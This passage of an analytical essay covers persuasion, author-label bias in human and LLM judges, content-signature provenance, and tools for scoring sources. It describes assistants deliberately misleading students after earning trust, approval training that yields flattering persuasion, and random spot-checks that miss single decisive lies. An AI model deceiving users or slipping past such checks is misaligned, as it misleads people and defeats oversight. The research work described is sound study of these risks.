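The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because 300 rewordings of one bad argument share the same flaw, and a judge who sees it once will probably see it every time. If all 300 pass or fail together, the chance of success stays at 1%. If they fall into 30 groups, and the variants within each group pass or fail together, the chance is about 26%. So the persuader needs arguments that differ in more than wording, and there may not be many for a given false conclusion. A judge could also listen to someone arguing the other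 side, who might point out a flaw she would have missed. But a persuader who learns from each failure can do better than one who draws variants at random.

The persuader's model of the judge also has to be accurate. If only half of the arguments that pass with the model would also pass with the real judge, the chance that the chosen argument succeeds falls from 95% to about 48%. If that argument fails, the persuader could send another, unless the judge has become suspicious.

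Hackenburg and colleagues ran a modest search of this kind in their 2025 experiments. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move a listener. At every turn, the persuader produced at least 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models. It raised a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers think those models may produce such similar replies that the search had little to choose from. All the candidates came from a single set of instructions, and they expect that a search across different instructions would do better.

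## The same argument under different names

A persuader who has found the best wording can still change the author named on the text. To measure how much the name matters, researchers keep a text fixed and vary only its stated author, so any difference in readers' judgments must come from the name.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same paper under different names, using a real submission to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation didn't distinguish them. The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then carried Inoua's name,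 Smith's name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Papers that passed the first round at this journal had a 93% chance of being published, so a recommendation to reject mattered a great deal. Reviewers who saw Smith's name had roughly three times the odds of letting the paper through as reviewers who saw no name, and those who saw Inoua's had half the odds. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They could not have been trying to please him, because he would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good opinion of the author improves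 the reader's opinion of the work. Highly cited reviewers were swayed as much as the rest.

These reviewers were specialists with the whole paper in front of them, so they should have had less need than most readers to rely on an author's reputation. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since a reviewer can't check everything and might trust Smith to have been careful. But both men wrote the paper, so Smith had been equally careful whichever name was on it. Verifying authorship wouldn't have helped either, because both names were genuine, and the choice of which one to print could still change the rejection rate by 43 points.

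One paper at one journal can't show how common this is. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the authors' country and university, and found only weak signs of bias. Reviewers can probably infer more from a laureate's name than from a university's. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the research, describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, but also warns that such biases depend heavily on context.

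### A human label on a bad argument

Nobody knows how many reviewers should have rejected Smith and Inoua's paper. Logical fallacies give a clearer standard, although even experts often disagree about them. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 US adults 32 reader comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a common fallacy. One commenter argued that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because that tradition had saved many lives.

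Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either no label or the same label on every comment: "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance", or "AI with human assistance". In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

Fallacious comments scored 2.40 on average without a label and 2.53 when the label credited an AI, but 3.35 when it credited a human and 3.37 when it credited a human with AI assistance. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. So the human label hid much of what was wrong with the bad arguments, while the AI label had little effect on their scores.

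Nahar and colleagues gave three language models the same comments and labels, and the models' ratings barely changed with the label. In the table, the scores for sound comments and all the models' scores are averages across labels.

| Who rated the comments | Sound | Fallacious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
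| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| People, "human" label | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |

People who saw no label separated good reasoning from bad at least as well as the best model, while people who saw the human label did worse than all three models. The comparison is rough, since people and models may use a five-point scale differently, but it shows that a model can ignore labels and still be a mediocre judge of arguments. Claude gave low marks to both sound and fallacious comments.

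People were more lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A person and a model working together might therefore catch more of these fallacies than either would alone.

The participants who saw a human label, with or without AI assistance, finished in roughly 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the label encouraged them to rely on a quick impression. These participants were no less confident in their ratings. The effect is surprisingly large for a label that gives so little information, and seeing it 32 times in a row may have made it seem more important than it would on a real website.

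### Models that react to the source

Michele Loi, of the University of Milan, found that models rate arguments differently under some names. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), he summarises his preregistered experiment, *The Argument and the Letterhead*. He collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator, which scored six short policy arguments on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments concerned AI policy in the United States, Germany's debt brake (its constitutional limit on borrowing), and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Each topic had two opposing arguments, and Loi attributed each one to different organisations or politicians in separate requests.

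The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and the College Republicans, a student group.

| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If Sol simply preferred the College Republicans, their name would have helped both texts by about the same amount. If one text were better than the other, it would have scored higher under both names. Loi therefore looked at the interaction, which is how much the gap between the two names changes from one text to the other:

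(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

The effect of the name must have depended on what the text argued, since neither a fixed preference for one organisation nor a difference in quality between the texts could produce this result. The most likely reason is that an anti-war group isn't expected to make a national-security argument. Loi is cautious about this explanation because the sources also differed in fame, credibility and expertise, which he didn't vary separately. He also had no version without a name, so he can't say whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it.

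An earlier exploratory audit shows the reasons that models gave. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for keeping the debt brake 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's views. In another conversation, it raised its score of an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets. There it counted the inconsistency in the argument's favor, reasoning that the economic need must be severe to overcome his ideology.

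The model received each version in turn in one conversation, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. Still, in its explanations, the model counted surprise against an argument in one case and for it in another, without stating a rule for telling the cases apart.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, found a more extreme case. They had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements while varying the stated author. As Loi recounts, agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when no author was given and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese individual would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. Its rating seems to reflect whether such a person would hold the view rather than whether the view was right.

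### Why one model can be both stable and swayed

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its ratings were stable in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but in Loi's they showed an interaction above 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. So differences between models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

The labels create different expectations. Knowing that "a human" wrote a comment about snakes doesn't suggest which side the comment will take, but CODEPINK's name does, so a text can clash with its label. Such a clash can also affect some tasks more than others. A false dilemma is a specific fault that a model can look for in the text, but the strength of a policy argument has no fixed answer, and a model that is unsure about its score may draw on anything else in the prompt, including the label.

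Even the plain "AI" label can affect models' judgements on a more subjective task. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), AI evaluators penalised creative writing by about 26 percentage points when it was labelled as AI-written. They could praise a feature of a text under one label and criticise the same feature under the other.

The studies' results may also differ partly because each measured stability differently. Loi's 0.05 corresponds to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Nahar and colleagues found that the labels had a small overall effect on their models, but no two labels differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. "Nearly stable" in one study and "swayed" in the other can describe shifts of a similar size, although Sol's reaction to CODEPINK is far too large to explain this way.

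Loi also found no interaction above 0.05 in any comparison he ran with GPT-4o or the specialised evaluator. He warns that this doesn't show that they are insensitive to sources. A persuader could search for an effective name just as it searches for effective wording, so anyone using a model as a judge should test it with names the arguments' audience would recognise as well as with neutral ones.

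### Choosing between sources that disagree

Sometimes a reader has two conflicting claims and no argument for either. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, in this position. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, events and organisations. One table might give one birth date for an invented person and a second table another. The researchers compared the model's probability of choosing the first answer with and without named sources:

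source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

They presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option based on its position. They also invented the sources, so no model could have learned anything about their accuracy.

All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Overall, they favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both institutional sources above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers let them answer that the question couldn't be settled, most models still usually chose one of the two claims, and the ranking barely changed.

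Preferring the registry seems sensible when a reader has only two dates, but the models favored a type of institution, so anyone who forged a registry's name or took control of a registry would benefit. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also overturn this preference. Repetition adds no evidence, just as Goldman's follower who believes whatever the guru believes adds none. Further training reduced the repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

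Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably reveal how it will choose between them when they conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared models' direct answers about credibility with how the models resolved conflicts. The two pointed the same way in 139 of 195 comparisons and in opposite directions in 38.

### Whether an AI label weakens persuasion

If people trust machines less than experts, telling them that an AI wrote a message might protect them from AI persuasion. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four lesser-known policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told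 others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and lowered persuasion by 1.0 point compared with the human label. Neither difference was significant. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the lack of a significant effect wasn't because people ignored the label. Only older participants reacted noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one.

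This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that labels mattered for fallacious comments but hardly at all for sound ones. Gallegos and colleagues used logical, evidence-based messages and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. A label might have a larger effect on a weaker message. Gallegos and colleagues also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some of the distrust. Their study ran in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

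Other experiments have mixed results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. The review also describes a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, especially when participants thought they were talking to a human.

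On the other side, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

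Labels work better on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that in two experiments, warning labels on AI-generated pictures lowered belief in the pictures' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera recorded it, and an AI-generated picture lacks that link. An argument doesn't lose its force in this way when a machine writes it. A label on an argument doesn't show whether the premises are true, so a reader who ignores it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

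Without labels, people often have to guess whether a text came from a human or an AI. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants trying to tell human from AI justifications for moral and other choices did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, asked 99 Polish students to guess who had created a GPT-4-written dialogue about exercise and mental health. About 62% correctly thought AI was involved. The dialogues had no labels, so the experiment can't show whether a label protects people, but it does show how students judged the content.

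One group read accurate advice and rated its credibility 5.3 out of 7. Another read moderately pseudoscientific advice, including the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and rated it 3.7. The last group read that muscles generate electromagnetic fields to realign neural pathways, and rated that advice 3.4, which was not significantly lower than the second group's rating.

Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about the limits of their own health knowledge trusted both pseudoscientific versions less (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but trusted the accurate version about as much as other students. They were no better at spotting the AI. Each group had 33 students, so the correlations are imprecise. Pseudoscience about electromagnetic muscles is also much easier to recognize than the false answers that GPT-4.5 defended in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

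A label would help more if readers had learned from experience how often the labeled source is wrong, as some of Jones and colleagues' participants did.

### Ignoring the source or weighing it openly

Loi uses the experiments on models to ask what rule an AI system should follow when it evaluates arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 had endorsed the rule that an argument's strength depends on its reasoning and evidence in one conversation, and the rule that considering the source is important in another. Loi uses the term "Platonic" for the rule that excludes the source. He proposes a rule he calls "Liberal", in a sense unrelated to party politics, that lets an evaluator weigh the source if it does so openly and by rules that other people seeking the truth together could not reasonably reject.

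The Platonic rule is clearly right when a reader can inspect everything, as with a mathematical proof, and Loi accepts it in that case. The experiments also suggest practical reasons for using it more widely. Reviewers who don't see an author's name can't be swayed by it, so an unknown author gets the same hearing as a laureate. This matters in a long reflection if good moral ideas sometimes come from unknown people. The rule is also easy to enforce, because an auditor can change the name and check that the score stays the same. Finally, it prevents double counting. If a model lowers an argument's score because it distrusts the source, a listener who sees both the score and the name may discount the argument again for the same reason.

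Loi's case for the Liberal rule begins with testimony, meaning claims that the listener can't check, which most of the material that AI systems evaluate contains. Suppose an argument's conclusion follows if two premises are true and the reasoning is valid. A listener has checked the reasoning and one premise, and gives each a 95% chance of being right. The other premise is a private observation, which she believes with 90% probability if it comes from a reliable witness and 50% if it comes from a stranger. If the three are independent, she can be 81% confident that the argument is sound with the witness and 45% with the stranger. Under a rule to ignore who made the observation, she would discard most of what she knows about it.

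The source can also be informative because of what it usually argues. Loi gives the example of a conservative institute that supports a carbon tax. People who speak against their own side can lose money, allies or reputation, so they rarely do it without a good reason. Suppose an industry-funded institute asserts 90% of the true claims that suit its funders and 60% of the false ones, but only 30% of the true claims that hurt its funders and 3% of the false ones. The last column of the table allows for a 10% chance that the message is forged, and assumes a forger would assert the claim whether or not it is true.

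| Claim | Likelihood ratio, certainly genuine | Likelihood ratio, 10% chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the institute's funders | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hurts the institute's funders | 10 | 2.9 |

A listener who starts at 20% and is sure that the damaging claim is genuine should move to 71%. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance of forgery, she should move only to 42%. Her estimate of forgery should rise to 57%, because the real institute would rarely have made the claim. Capture has the same effect, so a captor gains most by having a source speak against its usual interests.

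Sol therefore had some reason to doubt that CODEPINK would make a national-security argument, and it questioned the attribution in its written evaluation. But the reasoning in the text was the same whoever wrote it, so that doubt should not have lowered a score for the argument's strength.

Loi proposes separate judgments of the quality of the reasoning and evidence, the source's credibility on the subject, and the chance that the attribution is genuine. An evaluator may let one judgment affect another, for example by trusting a premise less because it depends on a doubtful witness, but should state the connection so that others can challenge it. Loi's proposal and the Platonic rule agree on how to judge the reasoning itself, so the dispute is about the premises that a listener has to take on trust.

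A defender of the Platonic approach could try to cover those premises with fixed rules, such as giving extra credit to anyone who argues against their own interests. Loi replies that the consequences of disagreeing with one's own group vary too much between people and institutions for anyone to write all the rules in advance. He prefers an evaluator that can reason about each case and revise its judgments when someone objects.

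Persuaders can also exploit that flexibility. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to admit a weakness before making a strong case, because the audience will then think the speaker is honest. An AI persuader could test thousands of such admissions and keep the ones that win the most trust while doing the least harm to its case. Loi accepts that a concession counts only if the attribution is genuine, the concession really disadvantages the speaker, and the listener knows enough to judge it. A listener can rarely confirm all of this from the text. Loi also accepts that a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its score, which makes open weighing of the source harder to audit than a rule that excludes it.

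Loi argues for the norms without testing whether training or instructions could produce them, so it is still unclear whether current models can keep the judgments apart. One test would be to ask a model for separate scores for reasoning, credibility and authenticity, then change the name on the text and ask again. If the model keeps the judgments apart, the reasoning score should stay the same.

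## Proving who spoke and scoring past accuracy

Loi wants an evaluator to judge separately whether a message is genuine and how credible its source is. Software can already do much of the work of checking that a message is genuine, and researchers have sketched tools for rating a source's credibility. With both, a participant in a long reflection could decide whom to believe without following the argument.

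### What a digital signature covers

Most authentication online depends on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, which are long strings of digits. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing and checking then take four steps:

1. The signer's software runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second document with the same one.
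2. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and the signer sends it with the document.
3. The reader's software computes the hash again from the document that arrived.
4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

In symbols:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the document)

result = Verify(public key, hash of the document received, signature)

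If the test succeeds, someone holding the private key signed exactly this document, but the reader still has to learn whose key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs a certificate that ties the public key to a name. The reader then relies on the authority to have checked properly and on the signer to have kept the key safe.

Content Credentials apply this method to pictures, recordings and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes the standard. As C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains, a program that supports the standard attaches a record when it creates or edits a file. An AI image generator, for example, records that the file is new, that AI generated it, and which tool did so and when. The program signs this record together with a hash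 of the file's contents and embeds it in the file. Other programs can add signed entries for later edits.

A reader can upload the file to a free checking site, which gives one of three main results.

| Result | What the reader learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Nobody has altered the file or its record since signing, and the signer is on C2PA's list | Whether the record and the content are true |
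| Valid | Nobody has altered the file or its record since signing | The same, and possibly whether the signer deserves any recognition |
| No credentials found | Very little | Whether the file ever had credentials |

"Trusted" means only that the signer is on a list. A ministry could stage a photograph, sign it and get the best result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, states that valid provenance does not prove that content is true.

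The signing device can also be a weak point. Young and colleagues argue that records from an ordinary offline camera don't warrant high confidence unless its hardware has a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip that protects the signing key. Without one, an attacker might extract the key and sign forgeries with it.

Attackers can also exploit how people read the labels. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph might use an AI tool to change one corner of the sky. The tool would correctly record an AI edit, and viewers who saw only a label such as "AI-modified" might dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend that sites for checking media show which parts of an image were edited.

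Arguments mostly travel as text, which is harder to protect. When the Microsoft report came out in January 2026, secure records worked only for text inside files such as PDFs and Office documents. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text documents the following month. But anyone can copy the words out of a signed file without the signature. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, may survive copying, but it is unreliable in short passages and often fails if someone paraphrases the text. A participant could therefore confirm that a file came from a particular philosopher, but not that a stranger had summarized her argument faithfully.

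### What missing credentials mean, and who uses them

C2PA advises readers to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing credentials can count against content, even though C2PA doesn't intend its standard to decide what deserves trust. How much missing credentials should count against content depends on how many honest people use the system.

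Suppose a reader thinks a photograph is 80% likely to be genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that no forger ever obtains trusted credentials. If 10% of genuine photographs carry credentials, 90% of genuine ones and all forged ones lack them. The likelihood ratio for missing credentials is then 0.9, and finding them missing lowers her belief only to 78%. If 95% of genuine photographs carry credentials, the ratio is 0.05 and her belief falls to about 17%. Missing credentials become strong evidence of forgery only when nearly all honest people use them, and they then count heavily against the honest people who don't. In a long reflection, those people might include the unknown thinkers whom a fair hearing is supposed to help.

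The standard is far from that point. In June 2025, PetaPixel, a photography site, spent two weeks testing a browser extension that reads Content Credentials and found it mostly useless. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) attributes this to companies introducing the standard so unevenly. C2PA began a formal product-testing programme that same month. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. By C2PA's own count, over 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but few of those applications can have passed the tests.

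Large platforms have joined anyway. LinkedIn and YouTube display the credentials, and in July 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved up to its steering committee. Fakti.bg's *You can now check any photo or video for AI elements* reports that checking tools now recognise files from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, using both watermarks and signed records. According to WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), the European Union's rules on AI-generated content became enforceable in August 2026, and the watermarking requirement applies in full from December. Even so, C2PA tells publishers to explain the credentials in plain language, because most of the public will not have heard of them.

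WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the standards work, says that the committees are made up overwhelmingly of company representatives, with barely anyone from civil society. Control over the rules matters because anyone who gained control of a list of recognised signers could add a forger or remove an honest publisher, and every checking tool that relied on the list would apply the change.

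### Scoring a speaker's past claims

Once readers know which statements really came from a speaker, someone can keep score. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, describes a tool for doing this with language models. Reliability tracking would work as follows:

1. Collect the speaker's past public statements in a database.
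2. Pick out and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the speaker did and when.
4. Combine the results into a score for each kind of claim, and let users inspect and adjust the method.

The tool could also show that someone is reliable on one subject and regularly overpromises on another. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence but admitted that novices can seldom look them up, an obstacle this tool would largely remove.

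Forethought expects several difficulties. Many claims are vague, so the tool would average each claim's score over its plausible readings. If a minister promises that waiting times will fall "soon", and this is true on a reading that deserves 70% of the weight and false on the rest, the claim scores 0.7. Speakers could protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting their mistakes, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Unreliable speakers would have a reason to attack the tool or create rival tools.

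The hardest problem is deciding what is true on contested subjects. Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. If users name the sources, a captor who takes over one can lower the scores of honest speakers who contradict it. If the tool marks the claim as controversial, the score doesn't reflect whether the claim is true. Most moral claims in a long reflection would be handled in one of these two ways. The tool could still show whether a moral philosopher quotes opponents accurately and keeps promises, which is useful but is weak evidence that the philosopher's values are right.

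A score is also an estimate from a sample. If a checker picks 300 past claims at random and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the speaker's error rate is below 1%. But if a captured source tells one important lie in 10,000 statements, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, and even then the checker must recognise it as a lie.

### Following the evidence and flagging the rhetoric

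Provenance tracing, another of Forethought's proposals, starts from a claim. Software would split a document into separate claims and mark each one as new or borrowed, and as a matter of fact or opinion. It would follow the citations back to the original data or judgment, and estimate links that the writer didn't state. It would then score the reliability of each link, taking account of conflicts of interest and of sources that cite one another in a circle. A reader who tapped on a claim would see the whole tree of sources.

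This would help when many sources repeat a single one. If forty articles all lead back to one press release, the tree shows one piece of evidence. It would also have helped the conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' experiments, who usually couldn't check the figures an AI gave them. Tracing uses both defences, because it uncovers the evidence behind a claim but the reader still has to trust whoever produced the original data.

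Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that errors would build up when models process one another's results. If a model reads each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a chain of five links right about 77% of the time, and a chain of ten about 60%. The system would also be hard to start because it makes most sense at a large scale. An AI answer without citations would count as a weak source, so developers would have a reason to make their systems cite evidence.

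Rhetoric highlighting, Forethought's more content-based tool, would mark misleading passages as a person reads, whoever wrote them. The software would identify a text's explicit and implied claims, retrieve the passages it cites, run classifiers trained to detect particular faults, estimate how serious each fault is, and choose which to show. The faults include logical fallacies, loaded language, selective quotation, hidden assumptions and misuse of statistics.

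AI systems persuade mainly through factual claims, so a tool that only underlined emotional language would miss most of their persuasive effect. A tool that compared each claim with its cited source could catch some of it, but claims without a citation would still need separate research.

Persuaders could also use the highlighter. Forethought proposes a version that would warn writers about weak reasoning before they publish. This would help honest writers correct mistakes, but dishonest writers could keep redrafting until no warnings appeared. The tool would then give them the model of the judge they need to search for a winning argument, as described earlier.

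### What the checks cost

Forethought estimates the cost of rhetoric highlighting from the time it takes to read. A person reads a page of 20 sentences in two minutes, or 30 pages in an hour. If software makes five calls to a language model for each sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the calculation is:

30 pages × 20 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3 million tokens

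To score a speaker, a model might check hundreds to tens of thousands of claims and use thousands of tokens on each. At late-2025 prices, that costs at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought thinks five calls of this size are probably more than the job needs.

| Tool | What it checks | Estimated cost | Who can share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | One speaker's past claims | Cents to hundreds of dollars | Everyone who hears that speaker |
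| Rhetoric highlighting | One hour of reading | At least $1, perhaps tens or hundreds | Everyone who reads the same text |
| Provenance tracing | The sources behind a claim | No figure, but high if it covers everything | Everyone who meets the same claim |

The ranges overlap, so scoring a speaker doesn't always take fewer tokens than checking a text. At 5,000 tokens a claim, a sample of 300 claims uses 1.5 million tokens, half as many as an hour of reading, while a sample of 20,000 claims uses about as many as 33 hours of reading. The main difference is how often people can reuse the result. A $100 score that 10,000 readers consult costs each of them one cent, and it remains useful when the speaker says something new. Checking a popular article can cost each reader just as little, but the check doesn't help with the next article.

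Private conversations with an AI remove much of this saving in checking content, because the system writes new text for each listener and nobody else can share the work of checking it. A 20-word sentence takes roughly 27 tokens to write and, on Forethought's allowance, 5,000 to check, nearly 200 times as many. Cheaper models would make both less expensive but leave that ratio unchanged. When tailored arguments arrive in large numbers, scoring the speaker therefore takes fewer resources than checking each argument, as long as the speaker stays the same and uses a name that has a record.

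### Whether people learn from a record

A track record protects people only if they act on it. Jones and colleagues tested whether students do by making their AI assistant right in all, half or none of its first four conversations with each student. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the student.

In the third experiment, that last conversation was harder for the assistant because it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant was therefore always arguing for a false answer. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded these students and the unsure students in the first two experiments, with the correct answers revealed after each conversation or kept hidden.

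| Assistant's first four answers | Unsure student, answers revealed | Unsure student, answers hidden | Confident student, answers revealed | Confident student, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

When the answers stayed hidden, a bad record did not detectably hurt the assistant, although students had some sense of that record. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

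Students who saw the answers adjusted, mostly by losing trust. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting as an assistant proved itself. But the assistants were persuasive from the first conversation, and reliance fell when people saw mistakes. Even after students had seen it get four answers out of four wrong, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of those who were unsure. Those students knew that it was often wrong but couldn't tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters because a deceiver can choose when to be wrong.

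The most worrying figure in the table for anyone who relies on track records is the 67% of students who gave up a correct answer for a false one after the assistant had been right four times out of four. They had been 95% confident in their correct answer on average. Among students who never saw the answers, 38% gave up theirs. An accurate record, which the students had verified for themselves, seems to have made them easier to mislead.

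The students had reason to follow the assistant. The researchers had designed the study so that two of the four confident answers each student had already discussed were wrong. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate future reliability, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives the assistant a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time and the student's own confident answers a 3 in 6 chance. On those figures, she should follow the assistant. The inference failed because the rule assumes that the fifth answer comes from the same process as the first four, and the researchers had changed the instructions.

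In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults took advice from either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5, and all saw the correct answers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the smaller gap may be that the human advisers often knew little about the questions and couldn't explain a correct answer well. People may also expect software to keep behaving as it has, though the experiment didn't test this.

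### Trust that carries over to what nobody can check

Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, described in 2021 how this could happen over months of ordinary use. A person's AI assistant gives her correct, relevant information about daily life, where she can check it, and sounds knowledgeable and wise in general. She begins to ask its advice on questions whose answers she doesn't know, and expects it to be more reliable there than her friends. Barnes proposed testing such a system by whether a person who uses it freely has about an even chance of coming to rely on it in this way.

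Barnes doubted that short conversations with a stranger, human or machine, could easily change what people do. People should have evolved to resist manipulation by those they don't trust, and friends and partners probably influence us much more than advertising. An assistant that has earned trust has the influence of a friend, and its developer can use it to give the same opinions to millions of people.

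This can happen without a captor planning it. Barnes pointed out that it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain correctly, because any rater can say whether an answer convinced them, but only an expert can say whether it was right. If user approval guides training, the assistant learns to be accurate where users notice mistakes and to sound convincing elsewhere. In one of her scenarios, assistants get the best feedback on disputed topics when they give strong arguments for the user's existing view and weak versions of the opposing arguments. Participants in a long reflection who consulted such an assistant would tend to keep the values they started with, while believing they had tested them.

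Jones and colleagues' results support part of this account. Trust earned on four questions carried over to a fifth that the student couldn't check at the time. But all five were similar puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether being right about physics makes an assistant more persuasive about ethics. They also suggest that the assistant may not need to earn much trust, since most people already trusted it a lot at the start.

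One partial remedy is to have experts secretly check a random share of the answers that ordinary users cannot check themselves. If experts check 5% and always recognise a misleading answer, an assistant that misleads people on 60 questions has about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.95^60). An assistant that misleads people on a single decisive question has a 95% chance of escaping. Random checks are far more likely to catch a habit, such as the flattery that Barnes expects from training on approval, than a single lie on a decisive question.

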